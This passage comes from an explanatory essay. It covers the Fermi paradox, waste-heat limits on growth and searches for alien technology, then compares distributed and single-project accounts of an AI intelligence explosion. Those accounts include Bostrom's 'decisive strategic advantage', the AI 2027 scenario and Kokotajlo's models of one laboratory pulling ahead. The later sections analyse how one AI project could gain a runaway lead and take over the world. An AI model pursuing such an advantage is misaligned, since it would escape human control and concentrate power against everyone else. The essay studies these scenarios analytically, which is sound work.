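A single date gives a little information about the number of steps. Suppose humans had a limited period in which they could industrialise, and did so nine-tenths of the way through it. That date would be about 3.5 times as likely with six steps as with one, but about as likely with ten steps as with six. If they industrialised halfway through, the date would be about five times as likely with one step as with six. But nobody knows when the period would have ended, so we can't even tell from the date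 whether there was more than one step.

Naudé's list of steps also has problems. Fertility in England and Wales peaked in 1871, according to Galor and Weil, so smaller families can't have been a condition for an industrial revolution that began in 1700. Hard steps should also be independent chance events. In Galor and Weil's model, a large population leads to faster invention, which leads to education and then to smaller families, so two of Naudé's steps, skilled people and smaller families, would follow from the first, a large population.

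## Would other civilisations accelerate, and what does the search for them show?

Nobody can tell from one planet how often industrial revolutions happen. A second planet with technology would help a great deal, and astronomers have been looking for one since 1960.

In a conversation at Los Alamos in 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked, "Where is everybody?" The Galaxy is about 10 billion years old, and crossing it should take much less time. In 1975 the astrophysicist Michael Hart calculated that settlers who spread from star to star at a tenth of the speed of light could cover most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years. Other estimates go up to 100 million years. *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (2026) adds that if life is common, and technology usually takes as long to appear as it did here, other technological species should have an average head start on us of 2.5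 billion years. Yet we see no sign of them, and this conflict is known as the Fermi paradox.

### What silence counts against

The puzzle depends on three claims: that technological civilisations are common, that they accelerate, and that accelerating makes them visible from far away. Suppose we would have only a 5% chance of seeing nothing if all three were true, and would certainly see nothing if any were false. The table shows how seeing nothing should change the beliefs of two people who start with different views. The numbers are invented, and the calculation treats the three claims as independent.

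| | Common | Accelerate | Become visible | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person, before | 50% | 50% | 50% | 12.5% |
| First person, after | 43% | 43% | 43% | 0.7% |
| Second person, before | 50% | 90% | 90% | 40.5% |
| Second person, after | 19% | 84% | 84% | 3.3% |

Both people should now think it very unlikely that all three claims are true. But the first learns little about any single claim, while the second mostly concludes that civilisations are rare. Silence doesn't show which claim is false, so people tend to reject the one they already doubted.

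The result also depends on how good the search has been. With a 95% chance of seeing nothing even if all three claims were true, the first person's 50% would fall only to 49.7%. *Undetected past contacts with technological species* (2026) counts more than 200 searches since 1960, none with a confirmed detection, but says they have covered only a tiny fraction of the possible signals. The lack of radio detections is therefore weak evidence so far. The absence of settlers is stronger evidence, because we would almost certainly have noticed a civilisation that had taken over the Solar System.

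*Spacetime contactability in Galactic civilization networks* (2026) separates the number of civilisations from whether neighbours could make contact, whether a network could span the Galaxy, and whether anyone on Earth could detect it. A galaxy can have many civilisations and still offer poor prospects for all three. In *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, Spahn and Teufl (2026) modelled life arising and evolving at random on habitable planets, and found that no contact is the expected outcome if Earth's timeline is typical. In that case, the lack of contact may need no further explanation.

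### Accelerating out of sight

Acceleration might itself make civilisations hard to see. Smart's transcension hypothesis, in which they turn inward, is one version of this idea. Garrett's is simpler and has an equation. He describes a civilisation's technology level, *K*, as

*K*(*t*) = *K*₀e^(*αt*)

where *K*₀ is the starting level, *t* is time in years and *α* is a constant growth rate. Below some level, *K*min, a civilisation's signals are too weak for us to detect. Above another, *K*max, it uses technology that our instruments can't pick up. The time it takes to get from one to the other is the detection window:

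window = ln(*K*max / *K*min) / *α*

Garrett assumes that *K*max is a million times *K*min. A million is about 2^20, so the window lasts about 20 doublings, however long a doubling takes. If *K*max were a trillion times *K*min, the window would last about 40 doublings.

Garrett uses the Drake equation to estimate how many civilisations we could detect at any one time. The equation multiplies the rate at which civilisations appear by the window during which each can be detected. With his optimistic values, one civilisation appears in the Galaxy per century.

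| Doubling time of technology | Detection window | Civilisations detectable now |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | about 2,000 years | 20 |
| 25 years | about 500 years | 5 |
| 5 years | about 100 years | 1 |
| 1 year | about 20 years | 0.2 |

If this is right, searches will mostly find slow civilisations, because fast ones are visible so briefly.

The figures depend heavily on human history. The first two doubling times come from the inventor Buckminster Fuller's estimates of how fast human knowledge was growing, and the 5-year figure is Garrett's judgement of what AI might bring. Nobody has a unit for *K*, so nobody can check whether a million is the right range. Garrett also keeps the growth rate *α* constant, although his doubling times for Earth get shorter. He acknowledges this and treats *α* as an average over the window.

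His best evidence is the change in Earth's radio leakage. Between about 1930 and 1990, most of it came from a small number of powerful transmitters that broadcast in narrow frequency bands, the kind of signal most searches look for. Since then, billions of weak digital devices that spread their signals over wide bands have largely replaced those transmitters. But Corbet cites a calculation that someone thousands of light years away could still detect our planetary radar signals, which astronomers bounce off asteroids and planets.

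The model also works only if almost every civilisation disappears from view. Suppose the usual window is 100 years, but one civilisation in a hundred leaves behind an automatic beacon that lasts a million years. The average window is then about 10,000 years, and the number of civilisations we could detect rises from 1 to about 100. Garrett lists such beacons among the things that could lengthen the window, but in this example the few civilisations that leave them contribute more to the average than all the others combined.

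Any civilisation that uses energy gives off waste heat, whatever its technology, so Garrett recommends searching for it. His explanation of the silence accounts for the lack of radio signals, but it accounts for a lack of waste heat only if advanced civilisations use fairly little energy. That may be possible, since computers now need much less energy per operation than they once did, but it is a separate assumption.

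### How long can energy use grow?

Perhaps acceleration is typical but ends early. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, so growth in energy use would eventually overheat a planet. World energy use has typically grown by 2–3% a year over the past century, and at 2.3% it grows tenfold every hundred years. Murphy (2022), in *Limits to economic growth*, calculates that at this rate it would take about 400 years for energy use to rise nearly 10,000-fold, from today's 18 trillion watts to the roughly 173,000 trillion watts of sunlight that Earth receives.

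| Years from now | Energy use (trillion watts) | Warming from waste heat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 0.01°C |
| 100 | 180 | 0.1°C |
| 200 | 1,800 | 0.9°C |
| 300 | 18,000 | 9°C |
| 400 | 180,000 | 65°C |

The temperatures come from Murphy's formula, which balances the heat Earth gains against the heat it radiates into space. They don't include any further warming from greenhouse gases. Murphy doesn't expect any of this to happen, and uses the calculation to show how quickly a modest-looking growth rate leads to absurd results.

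In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) applied similar reasoning to Earth-like planets in general. They found that if energy use grows by about 1% a year, a planet becomes uninhabitable within about 1,000 years of the start of industrial growth. At 2.3% growth, using solar power instead of nuclear would delay this by only about 50 years. Even perfect panels absorb light that the ground would have reflected, so they would cause about 30% as much heating as nuclear power.

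Balbi and Lingam also calculate that a civilisation confined to its planet can't get past 0.85 to 0.9 on the Kardashev scale, where humanity is at about 0.73. This doesn't fit the rest of their paper. A civilisation at 0.9 uses a thousand trillion watts, which by their formula would warm Earth by only about 0.6°C. They expect a planet to start losing its water after about 42°C of warming, which would take roughly 90,000 trillion watts, or 1.1 on the scale. There is still a limit on how much power such a civilisation can use, but it is about a hundred times higher than they say.

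A civilisation could avoid this limit by moving its industry into space, where it can get rid of heat over a much larger area. That only postpones the problem if growth continues at the same rate. On Murphy's figures, energy use would match the Sun's entire output in 1,300 years and that of every star in the Galaxy 1,100 years later. Even light takes about 100,000 years to cross the Galaxy, so the civilisation couldn't reach most of those stars in time. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search* (2018) also argues that a civilisation must slow its growth in energy use, because sustaining it would require expanding faster than is physically possible.

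Technology could also keep improving while energy use stays level. Murphy thinks efficiency can't rise for long, since the best lamps are already within a factor of three of the theoretical limit. He argues that the economy would have to stop growing too. If food, energy and materials made up half of the economy, and their supply stayed fixed while the economy kept growing tenfold a century, their share would fall to 5% after one century and 0.5% after two. Necessities would then cost almost nothing, which he finds absurd when their supply is fixed. But his argument is about output, and he accepts that innovation could continue after output stops growing. The waste-heat limit therefore rules out endless growth in energy use, but it can't be used to work out when invention has to slow down.

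### Slowing down or burning out

*The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (Haqq-Misra and Baum, 2009) uses limits like these to explain the silence. Hart had assumed that aliens would spread across the Galaxy as people had spread across Earth. Haqq-Misra and Baum reply that exponentially expanding human populations eventually run short of resources, while others, such as the !Kung San of the Kalahari, are intelligent and don't expand that way. They conclude that the silence is evidence only against civilisations that grow fast and keep growing. Slow-growing civilisations may still exist, as may the survivors or ruins of fast-growing ones.

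They give Easter Island as an example of a society that probably used up its resources and collapsed, but a 2024 study of ancient islanders' DNA found no sign of a collapse before Europeans arrived.

Slow growth also isn't enough to explain the silence. The Galaxy has at least 100 billion stars, and a civilisation starting from one star would need only 37 doublings to settle that many. With a head start of 2.5 billion years, it could have finished by now even if its number of settled stars doubled only once every 65 million years or so. The sustainability solution therefore requires nearly every civilisation's expansion to stop altogether or end in collapse.

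Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, give a reason why other civilisations might accelerate. They start from research by Luís Bettencourt and colleagues, who found that a city's wages, patents and total energy use grow faster than its population, roughly as population to the power 1.2. A population that grows in this way heads for a finite-time singularity, meaning that its size would become infinite at a finite date. In the equation used earlier for long-run growth, *B* would be 0.2. To avoid running out of resources, the city has to keep making major innovations that reset its growth.

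The time between these resets shrinks as the population grows. With a power of 1.2, ten times as many people means 63% as much time, so a civilisation that had 50 years to find one innovation would have about 32 after growing tenfold and 20 after growing tenfold again. Wong and Bartlett propose that the internet is turning the world into one city, and that other civilisations would become similarly connected. Eventually the next innovation comes too late, and the civilisation collapses or shrinks. They call this burnout. Alternatively, a civilisation sees the danger and deliberately puts stability ahead of growth, which they call a "homeostatic awakening".

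They think, with a power between 1 and 2, a civilisation could in theory keep meeting its deadlines forever, but this is true only if its population grows by a similar number of people between resets. If it grows by a similar percentage instead, all the deadlines fall within a finite time for any power above 1.

Wong and Bartlett acknowledge that they assume a lot and that there is no evidence for their hypothesis yet. Their human precedents for an awakening include the ban on chemicals that damage the ozone layer and the fall in nuclear warheads from over 70,000 to under 14,000. But the slowdown in population growth is a better test, and it fits neither of their outcomes, because it happened without a collapse and mostly without planning. They allow, though, that a civilisation might stabilise by accident.

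A civilisation could also damage its climate before waste heat became important. Savitch, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Triggering A Climate Change Dominated "Anthropocene"*, modelled civilisations that burn fuel on planets with various initial amounts of carbon dioxide, at various distances from a star like the Sun. In the model, burning fuel raises the birth rate, but it also warms the planet, which raises the death rate. Across much of the range they tried, warming stopped population growth well before the planet was full.

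The result shows how easily a civilisation could cause serious climate change, but not how often one would die out as a result. The simulated civilisations never respond to the warming, and nothing removes carbon dioxide from the air, so temperatures keep rising as long as the civilisation survives. The model also assumes that technology raises birth rates indefinitely, whereas on Earth richer people have fewer children. An earlier model by the same group had three outcomes: a smooth approach to a stable population, a boom followed by a partial die-off, and complete collapse.

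### Levelling off

In Corbet's account, technology can reach a plateau without a catastrophe. Civilisations on the plateau may be well ahead of us, but they have not made another leap as large as the use of electricity. Physicists may yet find out what dark matter is, but he sees no obvious way to use that knowledge to build anything. Civilisations on the plateau do not build anything big enough for us to notice, and nearly all civilisations will already be there if they last much longer than the few centuries humans have had advanced technology.

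He also assumes that there is a "modest" number of them. Because there is no evidence for a particular figure, he picks 100,000, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale between one civilisation and 10 billion.

The plateau doesn't explain why nobody has sent probes everywhere. Corbet says even current technology might get a spacecraft to the nearest stars, and a civilisation would need to launch only one probe that could copy itself. He suggests that civilisations lose interest after finding a few others much like themselves, and fear what intelligent probes might become. He admits this may be the weakest part of his argument. If each of 100,000 civilisations had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of sending such probes, the chance that none did would be about 1 in 22,000. Physical limits could stop all of them, but boredom and fear are less likely to.

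AI makes this problem worse. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that once machines can design, build, launch and repair spacecraft by themselves, probes become very cheap, while a backup copy of a civilisation's knowledge remains extremely valuable. To account for the lack of probes, the paper favours the explanation that no civilisation with this ability ever arose close enough to reach us. The alternatives require many independent societies to show the same restraint, expand very thinly or stay hidden.

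A milder possibility is that only energy use levels off. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024) suggests that the expectation of endless exponential growth may be an anthropocentric bias, left over from the unusually rapid growth that began in the 1950s. In 1975 the astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner projected energy use assuming growth of 7% a year, but growth has since slowed to about 2%.

The study uses ten scenarios for humanity's technology 1,000 years from now. In nine of them, energy use ranges from a twentieth of today's level to about 33 times today's level. Balbi and Lingam describe the tenth as machine intelligences expanding into space at 1% growth a year, and its energy use is about 17,000 times today's. Several of the low-energy societies operate as far out as Neptune or beyond, so a civilisation could spread through its planetary system without becoming much easier to see.

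The researchers built these scenarios by combining political, economic, social and technological conditions and discarding inconsistent combinations. The scenarios therefore show what is possible, and nine out of ten doesn't mean a 90% probability. The warning about bias also applies in the other direction. Someone who grew up in the 1950s might expect endless growth and someone looking at recent figures might expect a plateau, but both would be extrapolating from a few decades on one planet.

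### What our own history can tell us

Arguments about other civilisations often assume that Earth is typical. *Fermi's Paradox* (2009) sets out this reasoning, known as Copernicanism. If Earth isn't special, its history should be about average for a planet of its age, and older civilisations would show us roughly what our own future holds. Some researchers therefore hope we are alone, because if civilisations often reach our stage and none gets much further, we probably won't either.

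Because of an observation selection effect, our own history of accelerating technology is not evidence of whether acceleration is common or rare. Every species with astronomers looks back on such a history, whether 90% of toolmaking species accelerate or only 1% do.

Some philosophers disagree, because they think our existence is evidence. If 90% of toolmaking species accelerate, there are 90 times as many species with astronomers as there would be at 1%, so on this view our existence favours the higher figure by 90 to 1. Nick Bostrom objected that the same reasoning would have made us almost certain, before anyone had looked through a telescope, that the universe is enormously crowded. Philosophers haven't settled this, so it would be unwise to rely much on the argument.

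The selection effect explains only what was needed to produce us. One accelerating region was enough to produce astronomers, so the effect doesn't explain why people in Mexico and the Andes also developed farming and cities without help from the Old World. But these separate histories aren't evidence about the earlier stages that all humans share, such as the evolution of language, and the hard steps may lie there.

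Selection also hides failures, because a species that destroyed itself soon after inventing heavy industry would have no one left to study its history. Humanity's survival so far is therefore weak evidence that acceleration is safe. Our existence also gives no reason to think that acceleration will continue, since we could be asking about it now even if it were about to stop.

### What would tell the explanations apart?

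Some discoveries would rule out several explanations at once, while others would leave two or three standing.

| Discovery | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Huge structures giving off waste heat around a star | Growth can continue far beyond one planet, so Corbet's plateau isn't universal |
| Radio signals from many stars that each fade within decades | Short detection windows, or burnout |
| Many planets with industrial gases but little waste heat | A plateau, or deliberate restraint |
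| Old pollution or ruins with nobody active | Burnout, or a civilisation that left |
| Life on many planets and technology on none | A rare step between life and technology |

The second discovery would need follow-up observations. If a planet's radio signals faded but its air still contained fresh industrial gases, its inhabitants had probably changed their technology. If the gases disappeared as well, collapse would be more likely. Wong and Bartlett suggest that civilisations close to burnout may be the easiest to detect, because they disturb their planets so much. The last discovery in the table would explain the silence but would not show whether civilisations accelerate once they exist.

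The best-known candidates for the first discovery are possible Dyson spheres, and two of them now have another explanation. A Dyson sphere is a hypothetical structure, or swarm of structures, that collects much of a star's light and gives off the energy again as infrared heat. In 2024 a search called Project Hephaistos picked out seven candidates from about 5 million stars within 1,000 light years, and later work added three more. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, observed two of the candidates with the James Webb Space Telescope. In both cases the extra infrared light came from a distant galaxy that lies almost directly behind the star. Images from an older telescope had been too blurred to separate the galaxy from the star.

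The remaining eight may have the same explanation. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) cites an estimate that galaxies of one dusty type are common enough to account for all seven original candidates. An infrared search for civilisations using most of their galaxy's starlight found none, although it could have missed any that gave off their heat at very low temperatures.

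Within our solar system, astronomers detected no technological signals from a comet that came from another star, Mogensen (2026) reports in *Search for alien technology on interstellar Comet 3I/ATLAS comes up empty*. Haqq-Misra and Baum point out that probes 1 to 10 metres across could be in the asteroid belt without our knowing.

Radio searches now cover many more stars than before. Margot (2026), in *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches*, concludes with 95% confidence that fewer than 6.3 in 100,000 stars within 20,000 light years have a transmitter that his search could detect and that always points at us. If transmitters pointed at us only 1% of the time, the limit would weaken to about 1 star in 160. Even the stricter limit would allow about 6 million transmitters if it applied to all 100 billion stars in the Galaxy.

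Garrett wants more searches for wideband signals, the kind Earth now leaks. *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars* (2026) is one such search, but its limits are still weak. It shows that fewer than about 1 in 19 roughly Sun-like stars has a steady transmitter above the faintest level it reports. A transmitter at that level would use about a thousand times as much power as humanity does if it filled the whole band and broadcast in all directions. A focused beam would need far less power but would have to be pointing at us.

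These limits are only slight evidence against Corbet's proposal. With 100,000 civilisations among 100 billion stars, one star in a million would have one. Margot's limit is equivalent to checking about 50,000 stars, which would have only about a 5% chance of including even one of Corbet's civilisations. According to *The First Decade of Breakthrough Listen* (2026), the project's survey with the MeerKAT telescope in South Africa chooses its targets from a list of about 32 million stars. If Corbet's guess is right, about 32 of those have a civilisation, though the signals might be too weak for the telescope to detect.

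## How do distributed and project-centred accounts of the singularity differ?

If astronomers found another civilisation whose technology had sped up, they probably couldn't tell whether millions of inventors or one laboratory had caused it. On Earth, the cause affects what people should do about AI. Stopping any one project would hardly slow runaway change if it comes from many interacting minds, but if it starts inside one project that leaves everyone else behind, the choices of that project's staff could matter more than everyone else's combined.

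### The case for a runaway project

I. J. Good gave the original argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called this an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it, a condition that quotations often leave out.

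The argument doesn't establish how much better each machine would be. The philosopher David Chalmers, who restated it in *The Singularity*, considers the key issue to be whether a gain in a designer's intelligence brings an equal gain in the intelligence of the machines it can design. If every generation of machines is 10% more capable than the one before, the fiftieth is over a hundred times as capable as the first. If each gain is half the size of the last (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), the machines' capability never exceeds that of the first by more than about 21%.

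Good's argument also works equally well if a thousand firms build these machines at once. One project can pull far ahead only if the process is fast compared with the time gaps between rivals. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates the importance of speed with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 others, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons were released after a delay. If the neutrons released immediately had averaged 1.0006 by themselves, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

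Advances in AI could also lead to further advances slowly or quickly. If better AI mainly helps engineers design better chips, someone has to build a factory before the next round of improvement can start. If an AI can improve its own software, the next round can start the same day.

Yudkowsky expects the gains to be large as well as fast, partly on evidence from human evolution. *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus* in much less time than *Homo erectus* took to evolve, so improving a mind doesn't seem to become drastically harder. People then invented farming, science and computers but couldn't use them to speed up their own neurons. An AI could use its gains to improve its own thinking, so he expects it to improve much faster than humanity did. He concedes that natural selection for intelligence probably grew stronger over time, which would make the later steps look easier than they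 were.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom focuses on the leader's head start. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he asks whether one project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough of a lead in technology and other resources to take over the world. He argues that reaching superintelligence a few months early could be enough. Leads of that length are ordinary. The Soviet Union, for example, tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did. Bostrom's argument therefore depends much more on a fast runaway than on an unusual lead. A rival three months behind would miss a week-long runaway entirely, but would go through nearly all of a thirty-year runaway alongside the leader.

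In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) expects the runaway to begin with a new kind of AI. He thinks intelligence has a fairly simple "core" that nobody has found yet, and offers the human brain as proof. AI built on this core would be far more powerful than today's and need far less computing, so a small team's system could go from unimpressive to superintelligent in a very short time. But a simple idea can take a long time to develop. The main ideas behind language models would fit in a short guide, yet researchers at several companies spent years turning them into useful systems.

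In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, also from 2025, a fictional American company called OpenBrain has its AI systems do more and more of its research and keeps the best ones for itself. Each system speeds up work on the next, so the scenario doesn't require an undiscovered idea. Chinese spies steal one of the systems, but China has fewer chips and still trails.

### The case for many small improvements

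Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in blog posts in 2008, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that uses its tools to make better tools. It would keep the improvements to itself until its costs were low enough to dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan could work.

The nearest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to develop better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had chosen the right technology years before almost anyone else, and had a skilled team devoted to improving its own tools. But by the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had broken up. Hanson argues that this happened because useful tools require thousands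 of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones accumulate among a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak, because better tools left the brains of the people using them unchanged. This is a fair reply, but it applies to every human project, so no company's history can show whether a strong loop would run away. The remaining evidence comes mostly from evolution.

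Yudkowsky thinks better brains gave our ancestors their lead over chimpanzees, while Hanson, in *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), credits culture, which let people accumulate insights once they had language and free hands. But both think chimpanzees fell behind because they couldn't copy what our ancestors had. Yudkowsky contrasts the chimpanzees with China, whose economy grew about 8% a year while Australia's grew 3%, because China could cheaply import existing knowledge.

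Hanson and Yudkowsky agree on most of the other factors that affect a lead. Hanson listed leaks, shared standards and dependence on suppliers among the factors that keep competitors close together, and said that a design whose quality depends on a few crucial choices pushes them apart. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work.

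The two accounts differ on how many powerful insights about thinking in general are still undiscovered. Hanson imagined a series of twenty, each of which doubles an AI's effectiveness and so helps it find the next. Together they would make it about a million times as effective, which he thought was far too little to take it from almost nothing to outdoing the whole world in a few weeks. He expected most of an AI's ability to come from a vast store of specific knowledge, which no single project could gather faster than everyone else combined.

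About fifteen years later, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scored their predictions. Yudkowsky had been right to dismiss Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts, which Hanson thought promising. He had also been right that AI would come before computer copies of human brains. But he had expected AI systems to be too different for their makers to share many improvements. Developers instead settled on neural networks, mostly of a single design called the transformer, so an improvement in one system often helps many others. He had also thought that a desktop computer from 1996 might be able to run a human-level mind, whereas much of the progress since 2012 came from far more computing power.

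Hanson did better on the predictions that matter most for whether one project can get far ahead of the others. Byrnes could reply that those predictions concern a kind of AI he expects another kind to replace. They also come from a period when people still did the research, so they are weaker evidence about what happens once AI does it.

### Were earlier intelligence explosions social?

Prescott (2013), in *The AI singularity and runaway human intelligence*, argues that people wrongly compare AI with an average person, when they should compare it with the collective intelligence of everyone in the world, including the AI those people use. This standard is much higher, and it rises as AI improves. But it keeps up with the leading project only if people outside the project can use AI that is about as good.

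The systems theorist Francis Heylighen argues in "A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out", his 2012 reply to Chalmers, that intelligence depends on constant contact with the outside world, so a machine could not become superhuman by improving itself in isolation. He expects superhuman intelligence to emerge instead from a worldwide network of people and machines, which he calls the Global Brain. His objection is strong against an isolated computer but weak against a company whose AI talks to millions of customers and runs experiments.

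In a 2010 blog post, the statistician Cosma Shalizi claimed that the singularity has already happened, as the Industrial Revolution. It brought unpredictable technological growth, upended society, and created vast, inhuman systems for processing information, namely markets and bureaucracies. No single project directed it. The claim holds for the loosest meaning of "singularity", a period of change too fast to follow. It doesn't count against a future intelligence explosion, which Yudkowsky distinguishes from a general economic speed-up. The Industrial Revolution also shows that progress with many sources can still concentrate power. Britain had less than 3% of the world's people, but by 1920 its empire covered about a quarter of the world's land.

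Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, argue that every earlier intelligence explosion created a new social unit of thought rather than upgrading individual brains. Their examples are primate groups, language, and the combination of writing, law and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy, so the accounting system was in a sense more intelligent than he was. They expect the next explosion to come from billions of people working with even more AI agents, and think a single giant mind may never exist.

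The invention of writing supports their claim well, because the first people to write had the same sort of brain as their illiterate grandparents. The older examples support it less. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over about three million years, which is plainly an upgrade to individual hardware. Evans and colleagues cite research linking primate intelligence to the size of social groups, but that research measured intelligence by the size of part of the brain, so if it is right, living in groups led to better individual brains. The link itself is also in doubt, because Alex DeCasien and colleagues found in 2017 that diet predicts primates' brain size better than group size does.

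The later examples also have a problem. Nobody in the last 5,000 years could redesign a brain, so any large gain in intelligence had to come from better tools or better organisation. The examples therefore can't show whether redesigning minds is useless or enormously powerful, just as the lack of human flight before 1783 couldn't show whether balloons would work.

An intelligence with many parts can also have a single owner. Evans and colleagues report that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce something like a debate between different points of view, and that encouraging this makes them more accurate. One company could run that debate, or even a million cooperating agents, on its own computers. The findings are therefore a reason to expect that a very capable AI will be something like a society, but much weaker evidence that many projects will share the result.

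### One equation for both accounts

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI could fit a century of technological progress into a few years. People on both sides could accept this, and they could also use the same equation for it. In the equation for invention given earlier,

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *R*^*λ* · *A*^*φ*

The left side is the speed at which technology (*A*) improves, and ∝ means "is proportional to". *R* is research effort, *λ* measures the returns to that effort (*ψ* in Kremer's version), and *φ* measures the returns to existing knowledge.

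Suppose research effort grows in proportion to technology. This is roughly true if AI does the research and *A* measures how efficiently it runs, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. Putting *A* in place of *R* gives

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(*λ*+*φ*), so the growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*^(*λ*+*φ*−1)

Growth speeds up if *λ* + *φ* is more than 1, stays exponential if it is exactly 1, and slows if it is less. With the values Jones used for the Industrial Revolution, *λ* = 0.75 and *φ* = 0.5, each doubling of technology would take 84% as long as the one before. If *φ* were 0, each doubling would take 19% longer than the one before.

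Existing estimates of *φ* don't settle whether progress would speed up. If *λ* is 1, the figures from Bloom and colleagues imply that *λ* + *φ* is below zero for the American economy but about 1.8 for computer chips. AI research may not resemble either. If its experiments need a lot of computing, more efficient AI researchers would still have to wait for results. Research effort would then grow more slowly than technology, which would make the condition for speeding up harder to meet.

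The two accounts disagree about whose *R* and *A* belong in the equation. For Hanson, *R* is the whole world's research effort and *A* is everything that people publish, sell or leak. The world economy may then grow extremely fast, but any one project contributes only a small part of the effort. For Yudkowsky, once a project's AI can improve itself, *R* and *A* are mostly the project's own. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* adds that one project can pull ahead only if rapid self-improvement is also the fastest way to make progress, faster than learning from everyone else.

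### A laboratory with a tenth of the world's research

Suppose a laboratory does 10% of the world's research. Everyone starts with the same technology, which the world's combined research would improve by 10% a year. To keep growth exponential, let *λ* be 1 and *φ* be 0, and assume no two groups discover the same thing.

In the first case, the laboratory's discoveries leak after six months, so its lead consists of what it found in the last six months. The laboratory makes a tenth of the world's progress, so its lead is 0.5%, which the world as a whole achieves in about 18 days. The laboratory stays about 18 days ahead for as long as this continues.

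Now let it keep all its discoveries while everyone else goes on publishing. The others improve by 9% a year. If the laboratory's technology is *x* times as good as theirs, it improves by

1% + 9% / *x* a year

The 1% comes from the laboratory's own work. The rest comes from public discoveries, which add a smaller percentage to its larger total. At first the laboratory improves by 10% a year and pulls ahead, but its growth slows to 9% when *x* reaches 1.125. From then on, even if it keeps all its discoveries secret forever, its lead stays at 12.5%, and the others need about 1.3 years to reach its present level.

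If all research became ten times faster, the laboratory would still end up 12.5% ahead, but its 1.3-year lead would shrink to about seven weeks. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, discovered this effect while correcting an earlier argument of his. In AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), he had argued that one project could gain a decisive advantage even if AI progress was gradual and spread among many projects. He thought a lead of 0.3 to 3 years might be enough if progress was 10 to 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, and that such leads were fairly common.

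In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Daniel Kokotajlo admits that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. He compares two projects to cars accelerating one after the other onto a motorway. If each relies on its own engine, the gap grows in metres but stays the same in seconds. If 90% of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, the gap grows only slightly in metres and shrinks sharply in seconds.

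The laboratory's strategy also depends on the others not copying it. If every group kept its discoveries secret, the laboratory would improve by only 1% a year, a tenth of the rate with full sharing.

### When one project could pull away

A laboratory's lead depends heavily on its share of the research. A secretive laboratory with 30% ends up 75% ahead, and the others need eight years to reach its present level, or about ten months if all research is ten times faster. Ten months is within Kokotajlo's range for a decisive advantage, and he thinks that starting with 30% of the important research would probably be enough for one company to gain such an advantage.

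If a project does half the research or more, its lead never levels off. In his original essay, Kokotajlo quotes the objection that no single project could plausibly produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined. In this example, a runaway project has to do almost exactly that. But the required share falls if the feedback is stronger, as the table shows by raising *φ* while keeping *λ* at 1.

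| *λ* + *φ* | Share of world research needed for a secretive laboratory to pull away |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 1.2 | 37% |
| 1.5 | 28% |
| 2 | 20% |

A laboratory with 10% of the research falls short in every row, but AI could raise its share. If its AI made its staff nine times as productive before anyone else had anything similar, the laboratory would do as much research as everyone else combined. If *λ* + *φ* were 2, making them a little more than twice as productive would be enough.

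This suggests a mixed view, in which progress comes from many projects until one of them automates enough of its research to outpace the others. *AI 2027* roughly follows this pattern. OpenBrain starts only slightly ahead, relies on the same published science as its rivals, and extends its lead once its AI does most of the research.

The weak point of the mixed view is that the laboratory must keep its best AI to itself. Selling access would make its rivals' staff more productive too, but refusing to sell would give up income that it may need for chips and electricity. Yudkowsky gives the example of Stephen King, who earns far more by selling a novel to hundreds of thousands of readers than he would gain by keeping it to himself. A laboratory could sell an older version and keep the newest one, but its advantage would then be only the difference between the two.

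Theft also threatens the lead, though perhaps less than it once did. Kokotajlo points out that spies had decades to steal the methods of the Industrial Revolution from an entire economy, while a single company would have to keep its secrets for only a few years or months. He thinks this makes a decisive advantage more likely than in the past, but he isn't sure it outweighs the tendency of leads to shrink as progress speeds up.

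### What each account predicts

| | Distributed account | Project-centred account | Mixed view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leads | Small, because laggards catch up | Grow quickly once a project's AI improves itself | Small until one project automates its research, then growing |
| Copying | Easy, because projects use similar designs and trade improvements | Hard, because the main advances are secret or suit only one system | Easy at first, then harder as the leader releases less |
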